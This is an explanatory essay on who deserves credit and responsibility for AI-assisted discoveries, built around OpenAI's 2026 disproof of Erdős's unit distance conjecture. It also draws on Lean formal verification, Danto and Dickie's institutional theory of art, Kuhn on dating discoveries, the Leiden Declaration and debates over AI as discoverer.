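# Who gets credit for AI-assisted discoveries, and why attribution matters for oversight

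## Credit, authorship and oversight in AI-assisted research

Attribution of AI-assisted discoveries concerns whom to name, reward and hold responsible when an AI system contributes to a scientific result. Readers could usually tell from the names on a research paper who found the result, who did the work and whom to ask about mistakes. AI systems can now write complete mathematical proofs, and the names on papers presenting them may convey much less. For example, a May 2026 paper disproving a famous conjecture in geometry lists only "OpenAI" as its author, the company that built the model that wrote the proof.

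### The unit distance paper

The conjecture concerns the largest possible number of pairs among n points in a plane that lie exactly one unit apart. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows barely faster than n, and no faster than $n^{1+\epsilon}$ for any positive ε.

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős's. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements of n points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit-distance pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI says the model is general-purpose, had no special training for mathematics, and produced the proof while staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The company published the proof with an abridged record of the model's reasoning and a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians.

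Readers questioned the author line within days. In *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), William Gasarch, a computer scientist who writes the blog *Computational Complexity* with Lance Fortnow, pointed out that the paper had no human co-authors. He added that Lijie Chen had used the internal model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had verified the proof. When a reader objected to "OpenAI" as an author, Gasarch replied that perhaps those three should have been authors. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that a great deal goes into creating a model that can do this, and that "singling out humans at the end of the funnel is simply inappropriate."

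Gasarch deferred to Bubeck because Bubeck works at the company. That is a good reason to believe him about how many people contributed, but a weaker one to let him decide whom the paper should name, since the company benefits from being the only author named. Some of the blog's readers called the author line marketing ahead of a stock-market listing.

Fortnow addressed the matter three days later in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). He agreed with Bubeck about this paper and compared it to the one that verified the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line but also lists its nearly three thousand authors at the end. Fortnow thought that OpenAI, if it published the proof formally, should likewise list everyone who worked on the model and name at least a corresponding author to handle the legal issues. So his comparison supports crediting a group, but not omitting the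 names of its members.

The outside mathematicians' contributions are easier to attribute, because each of them signed the companion paper and wrote a section of it under their own name. They did different jobs, though, which the phrase "nine mathematicians verified the proof" obscures. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Daniel Litt recounts that Sellke and Sawhney asked him to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Litt is not involved with OpenAI, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* noted, though the company did choose him. Will Sawin simplified the proof by showing that one prime number could replace the many the model had used. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that he lacked the background to assess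 the disproof in detail and commented instead on what it implied about AI.

The nine produced a shorter proof, from which one can extract a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin's solo paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), raised it to about 0.014.

### Four questions in one

"Whose proof is it?" runs together at least four questions, and in this case they have different answers.

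One is who had the idea. Erdős had built his own best arrangement from a square grid. The model took the decisive step of replacing the grid with points drawn from an endless sequence of more and more complicated number systems, called number fields of increasing degree. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample in number fields himself. He had thought of increasing the degree, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" and made no progress. The model's ingredients came from published human work, though, and Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the OpenAI paper did not properly reference some closely related papers.

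The list of who did the work is longer. OpenAI's staff built and trained the model. According to Alon and colleagues, the model then generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People inside and outside the company checked the proof. A commenter on Gasarch's post noted that the paper prints the prompt and that an AI system generated it, so even the prompt has no obvious human writer.

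The party named is a company, and a company name does not tell a reader which person to write to about a faulty step. OpenAI addressed responsibility more directly in August, when it released a further batch of AI-generated proofs. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company argued that claiming human authorship for such proofs would misrepresent how they came about, and added that "we take responsibility for their correctness". That separates the source of an argument from the party responsible for it, but the "we" still refers to a company.

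### The vocabulary

*Attribution* is a statement of who or what produced which part of a result. The unit distance proof already has several attributions. Its author line lists "OpenAI", while Alon and colleagues attribute the theorem to "an internal model at OpenAI". Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, wrote that artificial intelligence had disproved the conjecture. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that the proof was AI-assisted rather than AI-generated. Gasarch reported Marcus's view and suspected that the two categories lie on a continuum, but he used "AI-generated" because he trusted the nine mathematicians.

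*Credit* is recognition for a result, and the jobs, prizes and standing that follow from it. According to a commentary from the Mathematical Association of America, a graduate student who had done what the model did "would now be a celebrity". *Priority* is closely tied to credit, and means being the first to make a result known. OpenAI has priority for the disproof and Sawin has it for the exponent of 0.014, although Sawin's argument builds on the model's.

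*Authorship* in scholarly publishing carries both credit and responsibility, and the rules emphasize responsibility. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The Association for Computing Machinery's stricter policy, which the mathematician Michael Harris quotes in *Quick clarification on authorship*, requires every author to be "an identifiable human being" who is accountable for the contents. A paper by "OpenAI" alone would not meet that requirement, but the company posted the proof on its own website, where no publisher's rule applied.

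*Disclosure* is telling readers, editors or regulators what part an AI system played. A researcher can disclose this fully without giving the system any credit or settling who is responsible. *Accountability* is the obligation to explain a result, correct it and bear a penalty if it is wrong. *Oversight* is the ability of people other than the producers to see how a result was made, check it and have it corrected. Litt's reading of the proof was oversight in this sense, even though he had no authority over OpenAI.

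### Tool, assistant, agent

How hard these questions are depends a good deal on how the AI system took part. Formal scales of autonomy make finer distinctions, but three rough cases cover most situations.

A person can use an AI system as a tool to carry out their own plan. For *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026), the sole author devised the method and argued for it without AI. AI systems helped write the code, speed it up on graphics processors and run the experiments. Attribution is fairly simple here, much as it would be with a statistics package.

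AI can also work as an assistant that a person steers, contributing some of the thinking as well as the labor. One example is *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points with no unit distance*, an October 2026 paper on a related problem. Its acknowledgements credit work with Anthropic's model Claude for the write-up, the computer-checked version of the proof, and the mathematical observation that an argument in an earlier OpenAI preprint also covers the case at hand. OpenAI's GPT then audited the manuscript. The observation is the awkward item to attribute, because mathematicians give each other credit for noticing that an old argument fits a new case.

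That disclosure is unusually specific, and often nobody could write one like it. Kashif Imteyaz, a doctoral student who studies human-AI collaboration, explained why in Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*. People pass an idea back and forth with a chatbot until they can no longer tell which parts were theirs, and they cannot disclose the chatbot's influence if they never noticed it.

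Lastly, AI agents can work largely alone. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model generated the mathematical arguments for the ten results of August, using computation that would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then translated each argument into Lean. The source of the ideas is easier to identify in this case than when a person and an assistant trade suggestions for days, but few people, if any, have worked through the reasoning as an ordinary author would have.

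### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code, so that a computer can check each step. A small core program, the kernel, does only this checking. More complex software may search for a proof, but the kernel must still accept any proof it finds. According to the Lean reference manual, mistakes in that software therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system.

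When Lean's kernel accepts a theorem, the theorem follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the file or its imports. Someone writing a proof can leave a gap by typing "sorry", which makes Lean treat the missing step as an axiom. A standard command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so it exposes gaps even in imported files.

All of this settles whether the theorem has a valid proof. The Lean manual notes that what the theorem means is a separate question, and only a person can confirm that the formal statement matches what was intended. In June 2026, for example, three AI systems directed from a single session took one working day to formalize a short disproof of Erdős's conjecture by the mathematician Levent Alpöge. The result, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* (2026), establishes that for every constant C there are arbitrarily large sets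 of n points with more than $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ unit-distance pairs. The term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks toward zero as n grows. OpenAI's theorem has a fixed δ instead, so it is considerably stronger. Either theorem could be summarized as "Erdős's conjecture is false", and Lean's approval looks the same for both. The project's description explains the difference, but someone who heard only that a computer had verified the disproof could easily attribute the check to the wrong theorem.

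Errors in definitions can be harder to notice. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison wrote out the stronger statement as a challenge for AI provers and specified ordinary Euclidean distance rather than the "sup-metric", under which the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical separations. Someone who used the sup-metric by mistake could place half of n points on a vertical segment of length one and the other half on a parallel segment one unit to the right. Every point on the left would then be at distance exactly one from every point on the right, which gives n²/4 pairs. Lean would accept this trivial "disproof", even though nobody had made the conjecture it disproves.

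The manual recommends extra precautions for proofs that may be misleading, including AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed. The strictest is to use the program comparator. A person writes the intended statement in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. The kernel can also have bugs. On 28 July, Lean (2026) issued a fix for a flaw that let malicious code pass off any statement as proved, even under comparator.

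Still, formalization greatly reduces what a person has to read. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of OpenAI's unit distance proof. The Lean version assumes two older theorems, whose statements the researchers compared with the original sources by hand. A skeptical reader could repeat that comparison, read the main statement and its definitions, and rely on Lean's kernel to check the rest.

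### Why credit bears on oversight

People decide whether to publish a prompt, read a stranger's proof, or give a name to which complaints can go. Credit is a large part of what researchers receive for their work, so the rules for assigning it plausibly influence those decisions. OpenAI released its model's reasoning only in abridged form. Wood cautioned that the success does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, thought that people might have been less willing to check the details if the final argument had been a bit longer, even though they were checking a celebrated result in a paper that carried their names. Most AI-generated results will offer checkers much less recognition. This case suggests that credit rules affect oversight by changing what people reveal, what they check, and whom others can hold accountable for a result.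 One case cannot establish cause and effect, but other cases can test the claim.

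## How a result comes to count as a discovery

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was valid before anyone read it. People who call it a discovery are also saying that nobody had proved the result before and that the question was worth answering. Philosophers of art have worked for sixty years on a related problem, which is how two objects can look exactly alike when only one is art. Their best-known answer, the institutional theory of art, is that something is art because of its place in a social practice, not because of how it looks. Historians and sociologists have proposed similar accounts of scientific discovery.

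### Brillo boxes and the artworld

In New York in 1964, the Pop artist Andy Warhol exhibited plywood boxes painted to look like cardboard shipping cartons for Brillo soap pads. In *The Artworld*, the philosopher Arthur Danto (1964) asked why these boxes were art when the cartons in a supermarket stockroom were not. He ruled out material, because the Brillo company could have switched to plywood without producing art, and Warhol could have used cardboard and still produced it. He also ruled out skill, because a man who painstakingly carved pebbles and called the result *Gravel Pile* would still have to explain what made it art.

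Danto concluded that a theory of art distinguishes Warhol's boxes from ordinary ones. Seeing something as art requires "an atmosphere of artistic theory, a knowledge of the history of art", and he called this background the artworld. On his view, Warhol's boxes could not have been art fifty years earlier, because there was no theory under which they would have counted as art.

Danto himself compared the acceptance of post-impressionist painting to a scientific revolution, in which people resist certain facts partly because accepting them would mean giving up a trusted theory. Critics who believed that art imitates nature could only see the paintings as incompetent or as hoaxes. To accept them, people needed a new theory in which the painters were creating new forms rather than failing to copy existing ones.

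He also argued that a new work can change what is true of old ones. Suppose critics classify paintings only by whether they are representational and whether they are expressionist, which allows four styles. If an artist makes a third feature matter, there are eight styles, and every earlier painting now either has that feature or lacks it. Something like this happened in the unit distance problem. Erdős's square grid corresponds to a number field of degree two. Once the model had used fields of higher and higher degree, that low degree became a limitation of Erdős's construction, although the construction itself had not changed.

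### Dickie's two definitions

George Dickie, another American philosopher, turned the idea into a definition in *Art and the Aesthetic* (1974). He proposed that a work of art is an artifact with a set of aspects on which someone acting for the artworld has conferred "the status of candidate for appreciation". Bad art also qualifies, because a candidate may never be appreciated.

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley objected to the official-sounding language. Governments and universities confer statuses and authorize people to act for them, but Dickie had described the artworld as an informal practice, and it is hard to see how anyone could act on behalf of a practice. Dickie (2009), in *La nouvelle théorie institutionnelle de l’art*, the French translation of a 1983 lecture, conceded the point and dropped the phrases about conferring status and acting on behalf of the artworld. *The Art Circle*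 (1984) gives the full revised theory, which defines a work of art as an artifact of a kind created to be presented to an artworld public, meaning people who know enough to understand what they are being shown. An artist achieves the status of art for a work by making such an artifact, without anyone conferring it.

"Artifact" here includes objects that someone uses without altering them. In Dickie's example, a person who digs a hole with a piece of driftwood has made it into a shovel, and a person who displays it like a sculpture has used it as an artistic medium. Dickie treated *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp exhibited as a sculpture, the same way. On this view, choosing and presenting an object can be enough to make someone its artist.

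### Objections and replies

The revised definition is circular because it explains works of art in terms of an artworld public, which can't be explained without mentioning works of art. Dickie admitted this but argued that it was harmless. He said people learn about artists, works and audiences together, much as they learn about laws, legislatures and courts, so an accurate set of definitions should be circular. This is a fair account of how people acquire the concepts, but it is less helpful to an outsider who wants to know which social practices are artworlds.

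Another objection concerns the artist who works in isolation. Dickie could account for painters who hide their canvases, because a painter who judges a picture unworthy of being shown still treats it as the kind of thing people show, and so presupposes a public. This reply does not cover someone who has never encountered any artistic practice. Danto accepted that the cave painters of Lascaux would never have thought they were producing art "unless there were neolithic aestheticians".

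The British philosopher Richard Wollheim posed a more damaging problem, which Fokt (2013) reconstructs in *Solving Wollheim's Dilemma*. If the people who confer the status of art have reasons for doing so, those reasons are what make something art, and the theory can leave out the institution. If they have no reasons, it is unclear why anybody should care about the status. Dickie replied that Wollheim had mistaken a broad cultural practice for an organization with meetings and officials, and later said that his own 1984 definition had removed the difficulty. Fokt doubts this, because one can still ask why novelists present their novels to the public and not their shopping lists.

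Fokt's own solution is that members of the artworld do have reasons, and that their shared beliefs determine what counts as a reason. For example, they treat beauty as a reason to call something art, but not the day of the week it was made. People in another culture might accept somewhat different reasons, so one cannot state the reasons without mentioning the community that holds them.

### When was oxygen discovered?

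Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, reached a related view by trying to date discoveries. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and an article in *Science*, both from 1962, he used oxygen as his main example. The Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele prepared a fairly pure sample early but published late. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas from heated mercury oxide and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance chemists then thought burning bodies gave off. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had identified it as a distinct component of air, but he also believed it contained a "principle of acidity", an idea chemists abandoned only after 1810.

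None of these dates is clearly right. If having the gas in a vessel is enough, everyone who ever bottled air discovered oxygen, and if a correct understanding is required, even Lavoisier did not discover it. Kuhn argued that discovering a new kind of thing means recognizing both that it exists and what it is, which takes time and often several people. The discovery can be dated to between about 1774 and 1777, but any more exact date is arbitrary.

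Kuhn made an exception for things that theory had predicted, such as radio waves and the elements that filled gaps in the periodic table. Scientists knew in advance what they were looking for, so they could tell when someone had found it. Disproofs of well-known conjectures are similar. Mathematicians knew from Erdős's conjecture what a counterexample would have to do, which is part of why they could agree so quickly that OpenAI's model had produced something important. Researchers would have less basis for agreement if an AI system proposed a new definition, or a material with properties that nobody had been looking for.

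### Recognition and hindsight

In *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981), the sociologist Augustine Brannigan shifted attention from the discoverer to how other people come to call something a discovery. He gave roughly four conditions. People must see the finding as a relevant and possible development in their field, as the product of deliberate research, as true, and as new.

Brannigan's best-known case is Gregor Mendel. When Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, readers took them as a contribution to the existing study of plant hybrids. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results and came close to a dispute over who had been first. Giving the credit to Mendel helped avert it, and Mendel became the founder of genetics. By then biologists had new questions, which they could use his 1866 results to answer.

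The condition of deliberate research is hard to apply to AI. Helliwell (2022), in *Art-ificial*, distinguishes systems that set their own sub-goals while producing a work from a system that could decide to make art in the first place. OpenAI's model found its own route to the disproof, but people at the company had chosen to test it on Erdős's problems. Their choice made the output an answer to a research question, which is a modest reason to mention these people in an account of the discovery.

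In *Scientific Discoveries and the End of Natural Philosophy* (1986), the historian of science Simon Schaffer argued that communities assign discoveries in retrospect, by picking one author and one moment out of a long process. The resulting stories also help a new discipline establish who founded it and whose methods its members should follow. If Schaffer is right, later scientists' needs partly determine who is remembered, and records from the time are the main check on later accounts.

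### Validity, novelty, importance and ownership

Wollheim's dilemma is a useful test of how far a discovery resembles a work of art, because the answer depends on which part of the discovery one asks about.

A proof is valid if each step follows from what came before, even if every mathematician rejects it. Mathematicians collectively decide which proofs to accept, but they can get this wrong. On Dickie's theory, the artworld has much less room for error about whether Warhol's boxes are art, because their place in its practice makes them art. An institutional theory therefore cannot explain why a proof is correct. Neither can Brannigan's account, which requires only that people believe a finding to be true. Many scientists treated the Piltdown skull as a discovery for about forty years, until tests in 1953 showed it was a fake.

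A result can be valid without being a discovery. A computer can add two forty-digit numbers that nobody has added before and prove the sum is right. The result is true and, in a literal sense, new, but no journal would print it, because it isn't important. Importance fits Fokt's version of the institutional theory quite well. Mathematicians can give reasons for caring about the unit distance problem, such as its links to other questions and the number of people who had failed to solve it. These count as reasons because of what mathematicians value.

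Novelty is partly a matter of fact, since an earlier paper either contains a certain argument or does not. But experts have to decide how different two arguments must be before the later one counts as new, and they can only compare it with work they know about. They may change their minds when someone points out an older paper, and experts did revise their view of one AI-generated proof's novelty in 2026. Danto's point about background knowledge also applies, because a reader who knows no number theory cannot tell which step of the unit distance proof is original.

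Ownership depends most heavily on convention, and the conventions of art and science conflict. Duchamp is the artist of *Fountain*, and few people think he owed credit to whoever made the urinal. A mathematician who found a stranger's proof and published it under their own name would be a plagiarist, however well they had chosen and presented it, because scientists expect the person they credit to be a source of the result. A company that selects and announces a proof therefore has a weaker claim to it than Duchamp had to his urinal, unless it can also show that it helped produce the proof, as OpenAI can because it built the model.

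Kuhn explains why some discoveries have no single date or discoverer, but not why one contributor should get the credit over another. Schaffer describes how later communities choose whom to credit, but leaves open whether they choose fairly.

### Who gets to be the artist

The sociologist Howard Becker, who acknowledged Dickie's influence, looked more closely at that choice. In *Art Worlds* (1982), he used the term "art world" for everyone whose cooperation a work requires, including the people who make the paint and print the books. His first example was the novelist Anthony Trollope, who paid a servant extra to wake him and bring him coffee so that he could be at his writing table by half past five every morning. Trollope wrote that he perhaps owed this man more than anyone else for his success. The servant isn't listed as a co-author because, by convention, people treat one activity as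 the core of the art, whoever performs it as the artist, and everyone else as support staff. These conventions can change, as they did for some recording engineers, who began as technicians and gained recognition as artists once mixing had become part of how musicians composed.

An early AI case shows what happens without an established convention. On 25 October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry picture of a man in dark clothes, for $432,500, after initially estimating its price at $10,000. A generative adversarial network (GAN) had produced the image. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one that generates pictures and one that scores how closely they resemble the examples in a training set.

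Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, list the people behind an AI-generated portrait. Obvious, an art collective in Paris, selected the image, printed it and brought it to market. Ian Goodfellow had invented the generative adversarial network (GAN), and Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala had developed the version that generated the portrait. The training pictures were by old masters. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, had written code to generate pictures in this style and posted it online. Obvious apparently used a lightly modified version of that code, and Barrat said the collective almost immediately began producing work identical to the output of the trained networks he had shared.

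Obvious received all the money, but its press release credited "an artificial intelligence", and Christie's told buyers that the portrait was not the product of a human mind. The publicity therefore credited a program that could not receive payment or object to Barrat's treatment.

In *Re-examining traditional concepts in aesthetics from the lens of AI*, Di Stefano (2026) applies the institutional theory to the sale. Di Stefano argues that Obvious made the image into art by choosing it, signing it with a fragment of the algorithm and placing it on the art market, and that the GAN was closer to a brush or a camera than to an artist. Di Stefano considers the rival view that authorship was spread across programmers, training data, curators and the algorithm, but replies that a GAN neither intends nor interprets anything. In *Interpreting AI-Generated Art*, Cascales (2023) argues similarly from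 Danto's later work, in which art must embody a meaning that someone gave it, a condition that surveillance footage, for example, does not meet.

These arguments explain how a computer's output became a work of art, but they give weaker support for the claim that Obvious deserved all the credit. Di Stefano compares engineers to instrument-makers, who supply tools but not intentions. The comparison fits developers of general-purpose software, but Barrat had set out to generate portraits like this one, and his networks already did so.

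A similar dispute broke out in 2022, when Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with an image he had generated by typing prompts into Midjourney. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* traces such disputes to the common idea that an artist has a vision, plans how to realize it and carries out the plan. Image generators take over the last step and much of the planning. That idea was always too simple, since Leonardo's apprentices may well have done some of his painting. Still, Allen could say that the vision was his, whereas in the unit distance case the model also supplied the central idea.

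### Agent or tool: the experiments

Epstein and colleagues then tested whether the way people talk about an AI system affects whom they credit. Participants recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk read a short story about AI-generated art, which involved an AI system and four human roles. The "artist" trained the algorithm, the "curator" chose the picture and took it to auction, the "technologist" created the learning algorithm, and the "crowd" made the pictures the algorithm learned from. In one version the work sold at a prestigious auction house, and in another it violated copyright and drew a fine.

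The first study measured how humanlike participants already considered the AI. Those above the median gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, against 3.03 for those below. The higher group also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, but not the artist, whose share of the total was therefore smaller. Seeing the AI as humanlike correlated more strongly with holding it responsible when the story ended in a fine (0.50) than when it ended in a sale (0.21). These correlations cannot establish which belief causes the other.

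In the second study, the researchers described the AI to some participants as a tool that a human artist used, and to others as an artist that acted on its own. Participants who read the second description assigned more responsibility to the AI and the technologist, and less to the human artist. The p-value printed for the AI, 0.0004, appears to be a mistake, because the reported t-statistic of 2.59 implies about 0.005, but the effect is significant either way. Estimates from the reported statistics put the sample at around 320 people and the shifts at a modest 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

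Participants also divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the four human roles, and the AI could not receive any of it. The agent description moved money from the artist to the technologist, and these effects were somewhat larger, at roughly 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. Calling the AI an artist therefore shifted part of the award when the work sold, or part of the fine when it drew one, from the person who used the AI to the person who built it. Under both descriptions, the artist still received the largest share on average, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

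Epstein and colleagues suggest that their participants would have wanted Barrat to receive some credit. That is plausible, but it is unclear which role in the story he would fill, and so which share he would get. He had trained networks, which was the "artist's" job in the experiment, so he may have had as good a claim to that role as Obvious did. The researchers also note that their agent description changed both what the AI did and how humanlike the language was. Either change could have produced the effect. The study predates ChatGPT, and people who now use such systems every day may react differently to the same words.

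If the effect carries over to mathematics, the wording of announcements matters. Senger wrote that artificial intelligence disproved Erdős's conjecture, which describes the AI as an agent, whereas Marcus's phrase "AI-assisted" is closer to describing it as a tool. The experiment suggests that Senger's wording would lead people to give more credit to OpenAI, which built the model, and less to Lijie Chen, who used it. Mathematicians who know how the proof came about may be harder to sway than strangers reading a short story, but most people who heard about the result were not mathematicians.

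## Who should be credited: people, AI systems or companies

The wording of an announcement may affect whom people credit, but it doesn't determine who deserves credit. In the summer of 2026, mathematicians began arguing openly about that question, mostly in response to a declaration whose signatories want only humans to be credited.

### Only people

In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands, to discuss the mechanization of mathematical research. A working group of sixteen then drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) and published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,300 people had signed it by about the end of July.

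The working group recommends that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community", not to automated systems. It gives two main reasons. First, mathematicians judge each other on merit, which they can do only if results have specific authors who take credit for them and answer for their correctness. Second, AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result." Models are trained on published mathematics and often fail to cite it, so naming a model as the author could further hide the people whose work it draws on. Under the Declaration, human authors are also responsible for complete citations, and should say in the paper if they cannot trace an idea to its source.

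Michael Harris, a member of the working group, gave a broader reason in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). He described the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. If he is right, mathematicians still have work to do on a proof that no person has understood, even if they are certain it is correct.

The Association for Computing Machinery's authorship policy, approved in April 2023, requires authors to be identifiable human beings who have made a substantial intellectual contribution and take full responsibility for everything in the paper (ACM, 2023). It explicitly bars both AI tools and collective authorship. Every policy examined in Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* also excludes AI systems as authors, on the grounds that authors must have integrity, take responsibility for accuracy and be accountable for their decisions.

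Authors must meet all three of ACM's conditions. This is a problem when an AI system has done the thinking, because the system isn't human and the people who ran it may not have contributed enough intellectually. In *Quick clarification on authorship*, Harris notes that OpenAI will have to identify human authors if it wants to publish any of its ten August results in an ACM journal. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts, and ACM gives drafting as an example of a contribution, but it lists drafting alongside conception, design and analysis. A strict reading of the policy could leave a correct and important proof with no eligible author.

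In *AI Authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) objects to the appeal to responsibility, arguing that human co-authors routinely fail to meet the same standard. A statistician may barely understand the hypothesis, the lead author may be unable to assess the statistics, and sometimes nobody can answer for the whole paper. Levy thinks it is arbitrary to demand of machines what journals do not get from people, although for now he would still require every paper to have some human authors.

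Levy's examples concern the ability to explain and defend a paper, but responsibility also includes being accountable to others. An editor can demand a correction from a co-author who does not understand the statistics, and a university can discipline that co-author for misconduct, but neither can hold an AI system to account in these ways. Levy's examples could also support the opposite conclusion, that journals should expect more of human co-authors.

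### A choice, not a deduction

Harris supports the humans-only rule but does not believe that anyone can prove it. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026), he argues that "author" is a social category with a history, and that communities use their values to decide who belongs in it. He calls these decisions political. Particle physicists have made them openly. In 1988 the council of a detector collaboration at Stanford decided that all the collaboration's physicists would be authors of its physics papers and that the first paper would also list the engineers. In 1994 the DØ collaboration at Fermilab required authors to work twelve hours a week for the experiment.

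Harris would personally reserve authorship for beings that intend to be authors. He writes that if a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the pile would not be the author. On responsibility, he notes that courts spent decades on claims over the gas leak at Bhopal, in India, without anyone suggesting that the leaking tank was at fault.

The Bhopal example is good, but the example of the blocks is less convincing. The blocks spell out a proof by pure luck, and that alone would explain why we give them no credit. OpenAI's model produced a long chain of relevant reasoning rather than getting lucky, and by August another of the company's systems had solved or made substantial progress on ten more open problems. Intention may also matter, but the blocks example doesn't show that.

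A community can decide whom to call an author, but it can't decide who found an argument. A rule that only humans can be authors would create a false attribution if it led readers to believe that a person had found a proof when a model had. The Declaration partly guards against this by asking mathematicians to disclose their use of automated tools.

Two prominent mathematicians, Thomas Hales and Timothy Gowers, declined to sign, partly because of the authorship clause. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. Gowers had attended the Leiden workshop and was one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he observed that nobody had credited that proof to a human and thought that nobody should. He also imagined a more autonomous AI that reads the literature, picks its own problems and formalizes its solutions,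 so that no one seriously doubts them. There would then be "nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for."

Gowers is more persuasive about credit than about responsibility. Someone would still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the theorem people think it does. The weaker and stronger disproofs of Erdős's conjecture illustrate this problem. Formalization also doesn't ensure that a paper cites the work it builds on.

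### AI systems as discoverers

If no human should get the credit for the unit distance disproof, one might say that the model discovered it. Many philosophers would disagree, because they think a discoverer needs mental capacities that AI systems lack. Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that those capacities are typical of human discoverers but not necessary for discovery. They add that recognizing an AI system's discovery does not mean the system could reasonably win a prize. Deciding who should get the honors would therefore require a separate argument.

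The view they oppose draws on cases like these two. In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an, China, struck fragments of clay figures, which archaeologists identified as part of the Terracotta Army buried near the tomb of China's first emperor. In 2004, paleontologists who had spent years searching rocks in the Canadian Arctic found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-limbed land animals. It seems natural to say that the paleontologists made a scientific discovery and the farmers did not.

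Philosophers have proposed three requirements that would explain the difference. A discovery should express the discoverer's competence in the field, involve some awareness of the strengths and limits of that competence, and draw on general knowledge of the domain. The farmers met none of these requirements, while the paleontologists met all three, since they knew what was missing from the fossil record, where to look for it and what their methods could show. AI systems also seem to fail, or at least their opaque workings make it hard to tell whether they pass.

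Duede and Friedman offer the discovery of pulsars, stars that emit radio pulses at regular intervals, as a counterexample. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed recurring "scruff" on the charts from a new radio telescope. She could not explain it or say whether it conflicted with any theory in astrophysics. But she saw that it differed from everything else on the charts, collected more data and took it to Antony Hewish. Hewish later received a Nobel Prize for the discovery, and she did not. People object to her omission because they think she discovered the pulsar. Duede and Friedman conclude that none of the three requirements is essential.

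That is probably too strong. Bell Burnell had a physics degree, and recognizing that an odd signal deserves attention takes some skill and some awareness of what one doesn't know. Her case does show that a discoverer need not understand a finding when they make it. This weaker conclusion is still useful, because people often complain that AI systems cannot explain why their outputs matter.

Duede and Friedman themselves hold that a discovery reveals or bridges an *epistemic gap*, a gap in what people know. Bell Burnell revealed one by drawing attention to something that existing knowledge did not cover. The paleontologists bridged one that biologists had already described. The farmers did neither, because they exposed the clay figures by accident and archaeologists had to work out what was new about them.

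Their main AI example is a Google DeepMind system that worked on online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must be fitted into as few bins as possible without knowing what comes next. A standard rule puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space. The system's language model wrote new rules as short pieces of code. A separate program tested each rule on sample sequences of items, threw out any that broke the constraints, and returned the best to the language model for improvement. After about a million rounds, the system had found a rule that nobody had considered. It packs items tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small for any item.

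Duede and Friedman attribute this discovery to the language model because its human users "could not have gotten there alone." But the same is true of the model, since people chose the problem and wrote the program that scored its attempts. The test would also give credit to ordinary instruments. Galileo could not have seen Jupiter's moons without a telescope, but no one says the telescope discovered them. Duede and Friedman exclude calculators because these only speed up work that people could in principle do themselves, but that reason doesn't exclude the telescope. They could answer that the AI system figured something out and the telescope didn't. But then their account would depend largely on figuring things out, which sounds a lot like the competence they had set aside.

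The case for crediting the unit distance model is stronger than the case for crediting the bin-packing system. Erdős had defined the gap precisely, and the model produced the whole argument without a scoring program that a person had written to guide it between attempts. On Duede and Friedman's account, it is hard to deny that the model made the discovery.

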